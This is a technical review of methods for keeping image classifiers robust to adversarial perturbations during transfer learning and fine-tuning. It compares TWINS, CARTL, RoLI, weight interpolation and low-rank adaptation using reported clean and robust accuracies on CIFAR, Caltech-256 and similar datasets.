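With λ at 0.005, clean accuracy is 7.3 points higher than with a frozen backbone, and robustness is almost the same. Weaker penalties raise clean accuracy further but soon remove most of the robustness. *CARTL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with a slightly different network and PGD-100. At 89.87% clean accuracy, the network's robust accuracy was only 0.22%.

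A likely weakness is that the penalty compares features only on clean images, so a network could match all of those features and still respond very differently to small perturbations. The method's main advantage is its low cost, since a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch reached 87.25% clean and 45.84% robust accuracy.

The penalty can also recover clean accuracy when the dataset stays the same. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned their robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.71% and robust accuracy rose from 22.76% to 23.44%.

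### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Interpolation needs no penalty during training. The developer fine-tunes the network as usual and then averages its weights $\theta_1$ with the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced this method, called WiSE-FT, to make fine-tuned models such as CLIP more robust to natural changes in the data. Averaging weights is usually not the same as averaging predictions. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), always returns zero. Two networks are less likely to be incompatible in this way if one began as a copy of the other, and accuracy stayed high along the line between the original and fine-tuned models.

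Adapting a backbone to a new dataset makes interpolation harder because the original network has no trained head for the new classes. If the backbone had standard pretraining, moving back towards its weights also moves the model towards a non-robust network. RiFT avoids both problems because it starts from a robust classifier for the same dataset. Zhu and colleagues found that the first small steps towards the weights fine-tuned on clean images even raised robust accuracy by about 0.3 points.

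The starting point matters for other mixtures too. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages networks that were briefly fine-tuned from one robust classifier against different kinds of attack. It reports that such short fine-tuning does not work well from a non-robust classifier. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) also considers the pretrained model as an anchor. It names Model Stock as the most closely related method, which interpolates layer by layer between the pretrained model and a few fine-tuned ones.

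### Two anchors that failed

Liu and colleagues tested whether existing methods for keeping a model close to its pretrained version help during adversarial fine-tuning. They started from a ResNet-50 adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255 and fine-tuned it with PGD-10 at 8/255.

Their model-based anchor adapts the feature penalty of Shafahi and colleagues to attacked images. For an attacked image $x'$, the loss is

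$$-\log p_y(x') + \lambda\,\|h(x')-h_0(x')\|_2.$$

The frozen network receives the attacked image, as in PMG-AFT, but this frozen network is robust, so its features should be a more reliable target. The data-based anchor instead keeps training the model on attacked images selected from ImageNet, using a second head for the ImageNet classes. Its loss adds the usual adversarial loss on the new data to a weighted adversarial loss on the old data.

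Neither anchor improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the anchors were too strong and interfered with learning the new task. However, they searched over penalty weights as small as 0.00001 for features and 0.001 for old data. A very small weight almost removes an anchor, so it is more precise to say that they found no strength at which either anchor improved both accuracies. They did not test a weight-distance penalty or interpolation, so these results do not cover those methods.

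### What batch normalization stores

TWINS instead preserves statistics stored in the network's batch normalization layers. Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, use these layers to keep activations on a similar scale. For an activation $h$, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(h) = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}} + b,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and standard deviation, $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $b$ are a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and deviation come from the current batch of images. The layer also keeps running averages of them, which it uses once training is over. A pretrained network therefore carries a summary of how its activations were distributed on the pretraining data.

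Suppose an activation is 1.5, the scale is 1 and the shift is 0. If the stored pretraining mean and standard deviation are both 1, the normalized value is (1.5 − 1)/1 = 0.5. If the current batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the normalized value is (1.5 − 2)/2 = −0.25. In a ResNet, the next operation is often a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The later layers would then receive 0.5 with the pretraining statistics and 0 with the batch statistics, even though no weight has changed.

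Standard fine-tuning replaces the stored normalization statistics with those of the new dataset. This helps the network adapt, but the weights no longer receive activations normalized as they were in robust pretraining.

### Two networks with shared weights

TWINS (two-wing normalization) trains two networks together. The Frozen Net always normalizes with the stored pretraining statistics, while the Adaptive Net uses those of the current batch. They share every weight outside the batch normalization layers, so the second network adds very few parameters.

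For each batch of $B$ images, PGD first builds attacks against the Adaptive Net. The Adaptive Net then classifies one half of the attacked images and the Frozen Net the other half. If $p^a$ and $p^f$ are their class probabilities, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B/2}\log p^a_{y_i}(x'_i)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B}\log p^f_{y_i}(x'_i).$$

The optimizer updates the shared weights using both sums. This encourages weights that classify attacked images correctly under either normalization. Splitting the batch keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary adversarial training. After training, the developer keeps only the Adaptive Net.

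Before training begins, an optional one-epoch warm-up moves the stored statistics towards those of the new dataset. This makes the frozen statistics more relevant to the new images, but they retain less information from pretraining.

### Gains in clean and robust accuracy

Liu and colleagues compared TWINS without the warm-up to ordinary adversarial fine-tuning (AT) on five datasets, including CUB200, which contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, and all figures are percentages.

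| Dataset | AT, clean | TWINS, clean | AT, robust | TWINS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77 | 91.24 | 48.46 | 49.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48 | 70.72 | 23.47 | 26.73 |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90 | 76.86 | 43.85 | 43.69 |
| CUB200 | 65.74 | 68.09 | 22.82 | 22.33 |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.09 | 64.98 | 12.30 | 14.37 |

The average gain was 2.18 points in clean accuracy and 1.21 in robust accuracy. Combining TWINS with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a KL penalty, gave smaller average gains of 1.46 and 0.69 points over TRADES alone.

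TWINS's gain in clean accuracy looks more reliable than its gain in robust accuracy. For the main results, Liu and colleagues ran each experiment twice and reported the more robust run. They also give averages over three runs. In these, TWINS gains 2.7 points of clean accuracy but only 0.5 points of robust accuracy, and it is less robust than AT on Caltech-256 and CUB200.

The largest gain in robust accuracy, 3.26 points on CIFAR-100, also depends on the baseline's settings. With ten times more weight decay, AT and TWINS both reach 26.69% robust accuracy, while clean accuracy is 67.92% for AT and 70.74% for TWINS. TWINS was designed to preserve robustness but has thus turned out to be more useful for clean accuracy.

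These gains recover only part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also trained a new head on clean images, with the backbone's weights fixed but its normalization statistics updated. This gave clean accuracy of 92.11% on CIFAR-10, 77.92% on CIFAR-100 and 81.41% on Caltech-256, with almost no robustness on the two CIFAR datasets. Relative to these figures, TWINS recovers over half of the accuracy AT loses on CIFAR-10 but only about a sixth on the other two datasets. The true loss is probably larger, because fine-tuning the whole network on clean images should give even higher accuracy.

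The warm-up increases the average clean gain over AT from 2.18 to 2.84 points and reduces the robust gain from 1.21 to 1.03, so statistics closer to the new dataset seem to favour clean accuracy. Stronger pretraining also helps. On CIFAR-100, raising the pretraining budget from 1/255 to 8/255 increased TWINS's clean accuracy from 68.55% to 72.59% and its robust accuracy from 25.97% to 28.62%.

### Why the frozen statistics change training

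Part of the benefit comes from information in the pretraining statistics. When Liu and colleagues replaced these with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every layer, clean and robust accuracy both fell. But this version still beat AT in some respects on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, so they examined gradient size as another possible cause.

With batch statistics, doubling the weights that produce an activation has no effect on the layer's output. In the earlier example, the activation becomes 3 and the batch's mean and deviation both become 4, so the normalized value is still −0.25. The output depends only on the weights' direction $u$ and not on their length, which implies

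$$\|\nabla_w L\| = \frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\|\nabla_u L\|.$$

Weight decay can therefore enlarge the gradient by shrinking the weights, without finding a direction in which the loss falls faster. The gradients also become noisier. With frozen statistics, doubling the weights changes the normalized value from 0.5 to 2, so this relationship between weight size and gradient size no longer holds.

On three datasets, TWINS had larger gradients than AT, without a clear increase in the gradients' relative variation. Liu and colleagues argue that this helps the network leave a poor starting point faster and makes the end of training more stable. A higher learning rate would also lengthen the update steps, but they tuned the rate for both methods, so longer steps alone probably do not explain the results.

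TWINS also has less robust overfitting, a drop in robust accuracy on held-out images late in training. On CIFAR-100, AT's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 31.38% at its best epoch to 28.52% at the end, while TWINS's fell from 31.60% to 31.08%. Their best accuracies are almost equal, so stopping AT at its best epoch would provide most of this benefit.

TWINS preserves pretraining statistics, but its weights moved away from their pretrained values faster than AT's did. A weight-distance penalty discourages such movement. Staying close to the original weights was evidently not necessary for better clean accuracy in these networks.

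### Freezing parts of the normalization layers (CARTL)

Chen and colleagues had studied normalization two years earlier in a different kind of transfer. They froze the early blocks of an adversarially trained network and fine-tuned the later ones on clean images from the new dataset. This avoids the computation needed to generate attacks during fine-tuning but makes it easier to lose robustness.

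They tested two changes, one that froze the learned scale and shift in the blocks being fine-tuned, and one that kept the stored means and standard deviations in the frozen early blocks instead of updating them on the new data. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 8/255. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and SVHN contains images of house numbers. The last two rows differ in the number of blocks fine-tuned.

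| Transfer | Neither change | Scale and shift frozen | Stored statistics reused | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 91.17 / 14.36 | 90.70 / 17.41 | 90.86 / 14.89 | 90.84 / 18.54 |
| CIFAR-10 to GTSRB | 93.02 / 30.22 | 92.13 / 32.22 | 89.29 / 32.22 | 88.94 / 34.53 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, 6 blocks | 95.29 / 3.88 | 95.16 / 4.90 | 95.24 / 9.22 | 94.86 / 11.52 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, 5 blocks | 93.47 / 4.71 | 93.41 / 5.64 | 92.92 / 12.45 | 92.10 / 14.16 |

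Freezing the scale and shift raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 3.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point each time. Reusing the stored statistics helped robustness more on SVHN but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points on GTSRB. The other drops in clean accuracy were small. GTSRB's traffic signs may produce activations unlike those of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, which would make the stored means and deviations a poor fit.

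CARTL (cooperative adversarially robust transfer learning) freezes the scale and shift and adds two other measures. During pretraining, it penalizes the distance between clean and attacked images' features at the point where the frozen blocks will end. During fine-tuning, it limits how much later layers can enlarge any remaining difference. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)},$$

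where $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. With β at 0.4, the matrix shrinks every difference to at most 40% of its size. Batch normalization can enlarge it again, so this does not guarantee robustness for the whole network.

When eight blocks were fine-tuned in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, CARTL reached 91.30% clean and 29.34% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning the same blocks without CARTL's two measures gave 90.82% and 18.54%. Limiting the weight matrices accounts for the whole robust gain here, since that measure alone gave 29.97% robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested only with PGD, so the gain still needs confirmation under AutoAttack.

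### Whether TWINS and CARTL conflict

TWINS improved clean accuracy with stored pretraining statistics, whereas reusing them in Chen and colleagues' experiments lowered it. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues' final network still normalizes new images with the old statistics, while TWINS uses them only to train the shared weights and then discards the Frozen Net. A poor fit between the old statistics and the new images therefore cannot directly distort TWINS's predictions.

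Both groups also had trouble with training when they relied too heavily on old statistics. Chen and colleagues report that training was hard to complete when they froze the statistics in the layers they were fine-tuning. In TWINS, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the level of guessing, when the Frozen Net's loss was given ten times the weight of the Adaptive Net's loss. That large weight also makes the training steps larger, so the frozen statistics may not be the only cause. A direct test would be to adversarially fine-tune the Frozen Net alone and measure its clean accuracy with the old statistics and then with updated ones.

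### Transformers have no stored statistics

TWINS can't be applied directly to most transformers, including CLIP's ViT encoders, because they use layer normalization. Layer normalization calculates the mean and standard deviation from each input's own features, both during and after training, so it stores no pretraining statistics for TWINS to use. Liu and colleagues tested only ResNet-50 and left an extension to layer normalization for future work. They expect their argument about gradient size to carry over, but the Frozen Net would need another source of pretraining information.

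The learned scale and shift are one candidate, since layer normalization has them too. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) trained networks on both clean and attacked images, with a separate scale and shift for each kind. Separating only these parameters worked about as well as using separate batch normalization layers, including in vision transformers. In a ResNet with layer normalization, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 was 16.90% with the scale and shift for attacked images, up from 11.80% with a single shared scale and shift.

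But clean accuracy with that set was only 62.56%, down from 75.12%. The set for clean images reached 88.41% but had no robustness, so to choose between the sets, a user would have to know which images an attacker had altered. The experiment also kept nothing from a pretrained model. An adaptation closer to TWINS would keep one frozen copy of the pretrained scale and shift, train another on the new dataset and use only the trained copy for predictions.

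## Training the classifier head first (RoLI)

Developers adapting a backbone to a new dataset normally add a head with random weights and train the two together. RoLI (robust linear initialization) first trains the head alone on attacked images, then fine-tunes the rest. Unlike TWINS, it does not need batch normalization, so it also works on transformers.

### How a random head changes the backbone

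The idea comes from research on ordinary fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a two-layer linear model that predicts $v^\top Bx$ for an input $x$. The matrix $B$ stands for the backbone and the vector $v$ for the head. With a target $y$ and the squared loss $L = (v^\top Bx - y)^2$, the gradients are

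$$\nabla_B L = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\,v\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_v L = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\,Bx.$$

The backbone's gradient is the product of the prediction error, the head and the input. A random head usually makes large errors, so the first updates change the backbone a lot, in directions that depend on the head's random weights. If linear probing has already found a head that fits the training data exactly, the error is zero and so is the gradient. In practice, probing leaves some error, so the gradient is small rather than zero.

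The last factor determines which features change. An update based on $x$ changes the features of another input $u$ in proportion to $x^\top u$, so inputs orthogonal to all the training data keep their old features. The head adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers, the correct output is their sum, and the pretrained backbone is $B = (1, 1)$. The only training input is (1, 0). A random head of 2 predicts 2 instead of 1, which gives the backbone a gradient of (4, 0). Training in very small steps ends with a head of about 1.82 and a backbone of about (0.55, 1). The model now gives the right answer for (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it predicts 1.82 instead of 1. Linear probing would have found a head of 1, which is correct for both inputs, so fine-tuning would not change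 the model.

Starting the head at zero does not avoid the problem. The backbone's first gradient is zero, but the head soon grows while the error is still large. In the example, the final prediction for (0, 1) would be 0.79.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, where the error is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. With 120 classes and small random weights, the head gives each class a probability of roughly 1/120, so the error is close to its maximum on almost every image.

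Kumar and colleagues proved that, with good pretrained features and a random head, the linear model's error outside the training data stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't help. With perfect features, starting from a linear-probed head keeps this error at zero, but linear probing alone would do the same. They could not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features, so the evidence for probing first is mainly experimental.

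Those experiments involved no attacks and compared three training methods on six datasets. The table gives average accuracy on test images from the same source as the training data and on ten test sets that differed from it.

| Training | Same source (%) | Different data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

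On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, probing first also reduced how far the features moved during fine-tuning, from 0.0188 to 0.0011. But almost all of the accuracy gain was on test images from a different source than the training data. On test images from the same source, which are the ones that matter for a single-dataset classifier, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

### Probing with attacked images

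*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023; presented at CVPR 2024) applies the two-step recipe to adversarial fine-tuning. Its method, RoLI, requires a robustly pretrained backbone. In the first stage, the developer freezes this backbone and trains a new linear head on attacked images. PGD computes the attacks through the whole network, although only the head's weights change. In the second stage, adversarial fine-tuning starts from that head and updates either the whole network or a small part of it.

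The attacks in the first stage matter because the gradient during adversarial fine-tuning depends on the head's errors on attacked images. A head trained only on clean images can fit them well and still make large errors under attack, which would again cause large updates to the backbone.

The main experiments used a Swin transformer adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255. Both stages used seven-step PGD at 8/255. The table compares full fine-tuning from a random head, the adversarial probe alone, and RoLI with full fine-tuning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

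| Dataset | Random head | Probe alone | RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
| CUB200 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.45 | 91.55 / 45.57 |
| Average | 76.28 / 40.04 | 79.01 / 37.45 | 84.01 / 46.25 |

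RoLI improves both clean and robust accuracy on every dataset, by an average of 7.7 and 6.2 points respectively. Stanford Dogs accounts for two-thirds of each average gain. On the other four datasets, clean accuracy rises by an average of 3.2 points and robust accuracy by 2.6.

On Stanford Dogs, the second stage contributes almost nothing. The final model has the same clean accuracy as the probe and is only 0.12 points more robust. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, both score 73.5%. This result shows the value of leaving the backbone unchanged, but it is little evidence of how best to fine-tune it.

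The backbone had an unusual advantage on Stanford Dogs because the dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include these breeds. Pretraining had already taught the backbone to tell the breeds apart, and may have included some of the test photographs. Full fine-tuning from a random head overwrote features that already suited the task.

The results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB200 are better evidence for combining the two stages. On all three, the probe alone has lower clean and robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, but fine-tuning from the probe's head beats both methods.

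RoLI also helps when the second stage updates only part of the network. Across full fine-tuning and three methods that train few parameters, including LoRA, it raises clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44. The caption of Hua and colleagues' main results table swaps these two figures. Full fine-tuning gains the most, as the theory would suggest, because a random head can distort the backbone most when all the weights are trainable.

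RoLI does not always improve robustness. On CUB200, it lowered robust accuracy for all three of the smaller methods by 1.5 to 4.2 points, while raising their clean accuracy. The probe is not very robust on this dataset, and these methods may change the model too little to make up for it.

### How much clean accuracy returns

Hua and colleagues report the clean fine-tuning baseline for two datasets. On Caltech-256, the baseline is 87.89%. Adversarial fine-tuning from a random head lowers clean accuracy by 10.5 points, and RoLI recovers 6.4 of them. On CIFAR-10, the baseline is 98.66%, and RoLI recovers only 1.2 of the 5.6 points lost from a random head.

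Most of the recovery on Caltech-256 doesn't require attacks in the first stage. Full adversarial fine-tuning gave these results when it started from a linear probe trained on clean images.

| Head before full fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.02 / 59.12 | 77.35 / 49.13 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 93.34 / 59.34 | 83.23 / 52.85 |
| Adversarial linear probe (RoLI) | 94.18 / 60.85 | 83.78 / 55.42 |

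The ordinary probe accounts for 5.9 of the 6.4 points of clean accuracy that RoLI gains on Caltech-256, and more than half of its robustness gain. On CIFAR-10, most of the small improvement comes from the adversarial probe. When the second stage updated only part of the network, ordinary probing gave about one point more clean accuracy than RoLI on Caltech-256, but less robustness.

These gains are much larger than the 0.6 points that probing first added on familiar data in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, plausibly because robust features are harder to replace. The model learned them through adversarial training on all of ImageNet, and once fine-tuning has overwritten them, Caltech-256 may not have enough images to rebuild them, since fewer than 15,000 are used for training here.

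Feature distortion is the likely explanation, but Hua and colleagues did not measure how far the features moved under RoLI. RoLI's second stage also used learning rates five to ten times lower than fine-tuning from a random head did. On four datasets, the search for the random-head baseline included the rate used for RoLI, so a lower rate alone was not enough there. On Stanford Dogs, RoLI's rate was below the baseline's search range. A useful control would train a random head at a high rate and the backbone at a very low one.

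### The extra training time and an independent test

Ordinary probing takes little compute because the frozen backbone produces the same features for an unchanged image every time. Adversarial probing takes longer because it must generate new attacks through the full network as the head changes. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured 0.71 hours for ordinary probing on Caltech-256 and 11.98 hours for adversarial probing. On Stanford Dogs, RoLI took 749 minutes, compared with 397 minutes for adversarial full fine-tuning from a random head.

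They also tested whether RoLI's result on Stanford Dogs held with a Swin backbone from the same collection of robust models. They trained and tested at two budgets, again using PGD-10 as the test attack.

| Training on Stanford Dogs | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, random head | 69.11 / 39.28 | 65.28 / 24.48 |
| Adversarial probe alone | 91.47 / 68.96 | 88.02 / 34.15 |
| RoLI | 89.39 / 64.64 | 86.15 / 36.56 |

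RoLI again gives about 20 points higher clean accuracy than a random head. But at 4/255, the perturbation budget used to pretrain the backbone, its second stage lowers both the clean accuracy and the robustness of the probe. At 8/255, the second stage raises robustness by 2.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points. Zhao and Bagchi did not tune every setting, and a lower learning rate might have kept the model closer to the probe. For a dataset this similar to the pretraining data, a developer could halve the training time by stopping after the first stage.

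The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shortens training further because it builds each attack in a single step of size ε. When Zhao and Bagchi used it in both stages at 4/255, RoLI took 182 minutes and reached 89.50% clean and 64.56% robust accuracy, both almost the same as with PGD. At 8/255, clean accuracy was two points higher than with PGD and robust accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

### TWINS and AutoLoRa used a different network

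Hua and colleagues' comparison also includes TWINS, which averages 74.38% clean and 36.41% robust accuracy, and AutoLoRa, which averages 69.62% and 39.32%. RoLI appears to lead TWINS by almost ten points on both measures, but the backbones differ as well as the methods. Hua and colleagues took the TWINS and AutoLoRa figures from the original publications, which used ResNet-50, while RoLI used the larger and more recent Swin transformer.

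On Swin, plain adversarial fine-tuning from a random head already beats both TWINS and AutoLoRa on average clean accuracy and average robustness, though its robustness lead over AutoLoRa is less than a point. These random-head results are the only fair baseline for RoLI here. Running RoLI on ResNet-50 would show which method preserves more clean accuracy.

### When probing is enough

A robust classifier can inherit its robustness from pretraining or gain it by fine-tuning on attacked images. Hua and colleagues separated the two sources by fine-tuning the robust Swin backbone on clean images only. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning gave 0.16% robust accuracy, while linear probing gave 47.10%. Training the probe on attacked images raised this to 54.47%, so most of the probe's robustness came from pretraining. On CIFAR-10, linear probing on clean images gave only 21.91% robust accuracy.

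To predict when an adversarial probe will do well, they compared probing with full fine-tuning on clean images. Their "transferred accuracy" is

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy of probing} - \text{clean accuracy of full fine-tuning}}{\text{clean accuracy of full fine-tuning}},$$

with both models trained on clean images. "Transferred robustness" is the same ratio for the robust accuracies of the two adversarially trained models. In the main experiments, Caltech-256 has a transferred accuracy of −3% and a transferred robustness of +11%. For CIFAR-10, the figures are −8% and −37%. Across 51 models on five datasets, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.896.

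A developer could therefore run two clean experiments, which take little compute, and probe adversarially only if the probe performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning. But the correlation is less solid than it looks, because Hua and colleagues paired every fine-tuning run with every probing run on the same dataset. For CIFAR-10, five runs of one kind and six of the other gave 30 points that are not independent. Differences between the five datasets may also produce much of the correlation. The rule predicts the probe's robustness, not its clean accuracy.

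### A bound on what the head can lose

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, explain mathematically why a linear head can inherit robustness. Let $h(x)$ be the backbone's features and $W_k$ the head's weights for class $k$, so that the class scores are $f_k(x) = W_k^\top h(x)$. If the model assigns $x$ to class $y$, an attack $\delta$ can't change this answer as long as, for every other class $j$,

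$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2 < \frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

The proof uses the lead of class $y$ over class $j$, which is the dot product of $W_y - W_j$ with the features. Moving the features reduces this lead by at most the length of $W_y - W_j$ times the distance moved, so a positive lead stays positive if the movement is small enough.

In the earlier example of the cat photograph, the text embeddings act as the head. "Cat" leads "dog" by 0.024, and the two text embeddings are 0.632 apart, so moving the image embedding by less than 0.038 can't change the answer from "cat" to "dog". The shift that changed the answer had a length of 0.076.

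A second theorem bounds how much an attack can raise the average loss. For cross-entropy, the bound is twice the length of the longest $W_k$ times the average, over images, of the farthest an attack can move the features. Nern and colleagues call this average the adversarial sensitivity score. A developer can compute it from unlabelled images before training a head. The bound is also a reason to keep the head's weights small. When Nern and colleagues added weight decay to a probe that transferred a robust CIFAR-100 backbone to CIFAR-10, the longest weight vector shrank from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46.

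By this score, a backbone can be robust on one kind of image but not on another. Nern and colleagues' robust ImageNet backbone scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, a set of scenes, where a probe kept 85.3% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the score was 15.7 and robust accuracy was about 16%. On Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, the score was 53.2 and the probe had no robustness. This matches the pattern for RoLI, where the probe does best on data close to the pretraining images. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* also reports a high correlation between a model's vulnerability on ImageNet and its vulnerability after linear probing.

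The conditions are sufficient for robustness but not necessary. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, the probe classified 56.8% of Intel Image photographs correctly under attack, but only 26.3% met the first condition. Every photograph that met it was robust. The theorems also apply only to the features the final model uses, so a score measured before full fine-tuning may no longer hold once those features change.

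Fine-tuning on clean images in the second stage can still damage those features, even with a good head. When Nern and colleagues probed the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it without attacks, robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 1.4%. *BIRD* (2025) still counts this clean version among the strongest baselines for transferring robustness without attacks. RoLI avoids the problem by using attacks in both stages.

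### Standard backbones and CLIP

If an attack changes a backbone's features substantially, there may be no linear head that is both accurate and robust. Hua and colleagues tested this by adversarially training ViT-B models that had been pretrained in three different ways, each with a randomly initialized head. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, full | CIFAR-10, probe | Caltech-256, full | Caltech-256, probe |
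|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ImageNet | 87.91 / 50.45 | 52.99 / 0.21 | 52.82 / 25.91 | 53.80 / 0.50 |
| CLIP | 78.53 / 45.26 | 74.88 / 0.00 | 37.16 / 5.29 | 26.06 / 0.54 |
| Robust, ImageNet | 89.32 / 51.62 | 84.42 / 35.81 | 71.01 / 36.68 | 79.35 / 48.22 |

Adversarial probing on a standard backbone yields almost no robustness and lowers clean accuracy, so RoLI's first stage does not help these models. Robust accuracy stays below 1% in the table and below 2% with a standard Swin, well under the 5% that Hua and colleagues give as an upper limit.

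Pretraining on more data did not make up for the lack of adversarial examples in pretraining. CLIP was pretrained on a far larger dataset than ImageNet, but it did worse than the standard ImageNet model under full fine-tuning on both datasets.

Hua and colleagues conclude that robust pretraining is necessary, but their results for full fine-tuning vary by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the standard ImageNet backbone comes within 1.5 points of the robust one on both measures, while on Caltech-256 it trails by 18 points of clean accuracy. Some runs that trained fewer parameters scored close to chance even on clean images. For example, LoRA on the standard ViT reached only 1.01% on Caltech-256. Such a low score suggests that training itself failed, and Ngnawé and colleagues argue that gradually raising the perturbation budget can make standard backbones usable.

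## Training few parameters (AutoLoRa and other low-rank methods)

RoLI's second stage can update the whole backbone or only a small part of it. The most common way to train a small part is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers first used on large language models. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times k},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

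The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 8, $A$ and $B$ contain 6,144 values each. Training therefore adjusts 12,288 values, about 2% of the 589,824 in the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ so that the model runs as fast as before.

LoRA's update is so small that it may not erase much of what the model learned in pretraining. If so, LoRA could keep clean accuracy during adversarial fine-tuning while training few parameters.

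### What low rank limits

Rank limits the number of directions in which an update can act, but not its size. Suppose a layer passes on two features unchanged, so $W$ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix. With $B = (-1, 0)^\top$ and $A = (1, 0)$, the update $BA$ has rank 1, yet it deletes the first feature. Doubling both $A$ and $B$ would make the update four times as large.

Low rank does give a weaker guarantee that a layer's output stays the same for any input $x$ orthogonal to every row of $A$, since then $Ax = 0$. At rank 8, these inputs form a subspace with at least 760 of the 768 input dimensions. But real inputs usually have some component along the rows of $A$, because training adjusts those rows to affect the training images. The guarantee also covers only one layer, and later layers receive inputs that updates to earlier layers have already changed.

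The usual training settings also don't keep the update small. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a learning rate of 5 for low-rank training and 0.1 for full fine-tuning, though the two rates are not directly comparable because they apply to different quantities. Weight decay would limit the update more directly, since shrinking $A$ and $B$ moves the model back towards its pretrained weights. A good way to test whether low-rank training changes the model less would be to compare the size of $BA$ and the drift of clean embeddings with the corresponding changes under full fine-tuning.

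### Separate weights for the clean objective (AutoLoRa)

*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) adds a low-rank branch that learns from clean images so that the backbone can learn mainly from attacked ones. This does not reduce the number of trained parameters, because the method still trains the whole backbone and the branch adds almost 5% more.

Xu and colleagues start from a loss like that of TRADES, which combines a label loss on clean images with a KL penalty on how much an attack changes the prediction. They measured the cosine similarity between the two terms' gradients with respect to the backbone's weights and found it very low, which means that the two terms often push the weights in unrelated or even opposing directions.

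For example, let the clean gradient be (1, 0) and the adversarial gradient be (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.6. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), so a small gradient step on the combined loss lowers each loss only 40% as much as a step on that loss alone would at the same learning rate. This conflict can arise only when training includes a separate loss on clean images, so adversarial training on attacked images alone avoids it.

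The evidence that the conflict reduces robustness is limited. TWINS had higher gradient similarity than ordinary fine-tuning and was also more robust, but the two methods differ in other ways.

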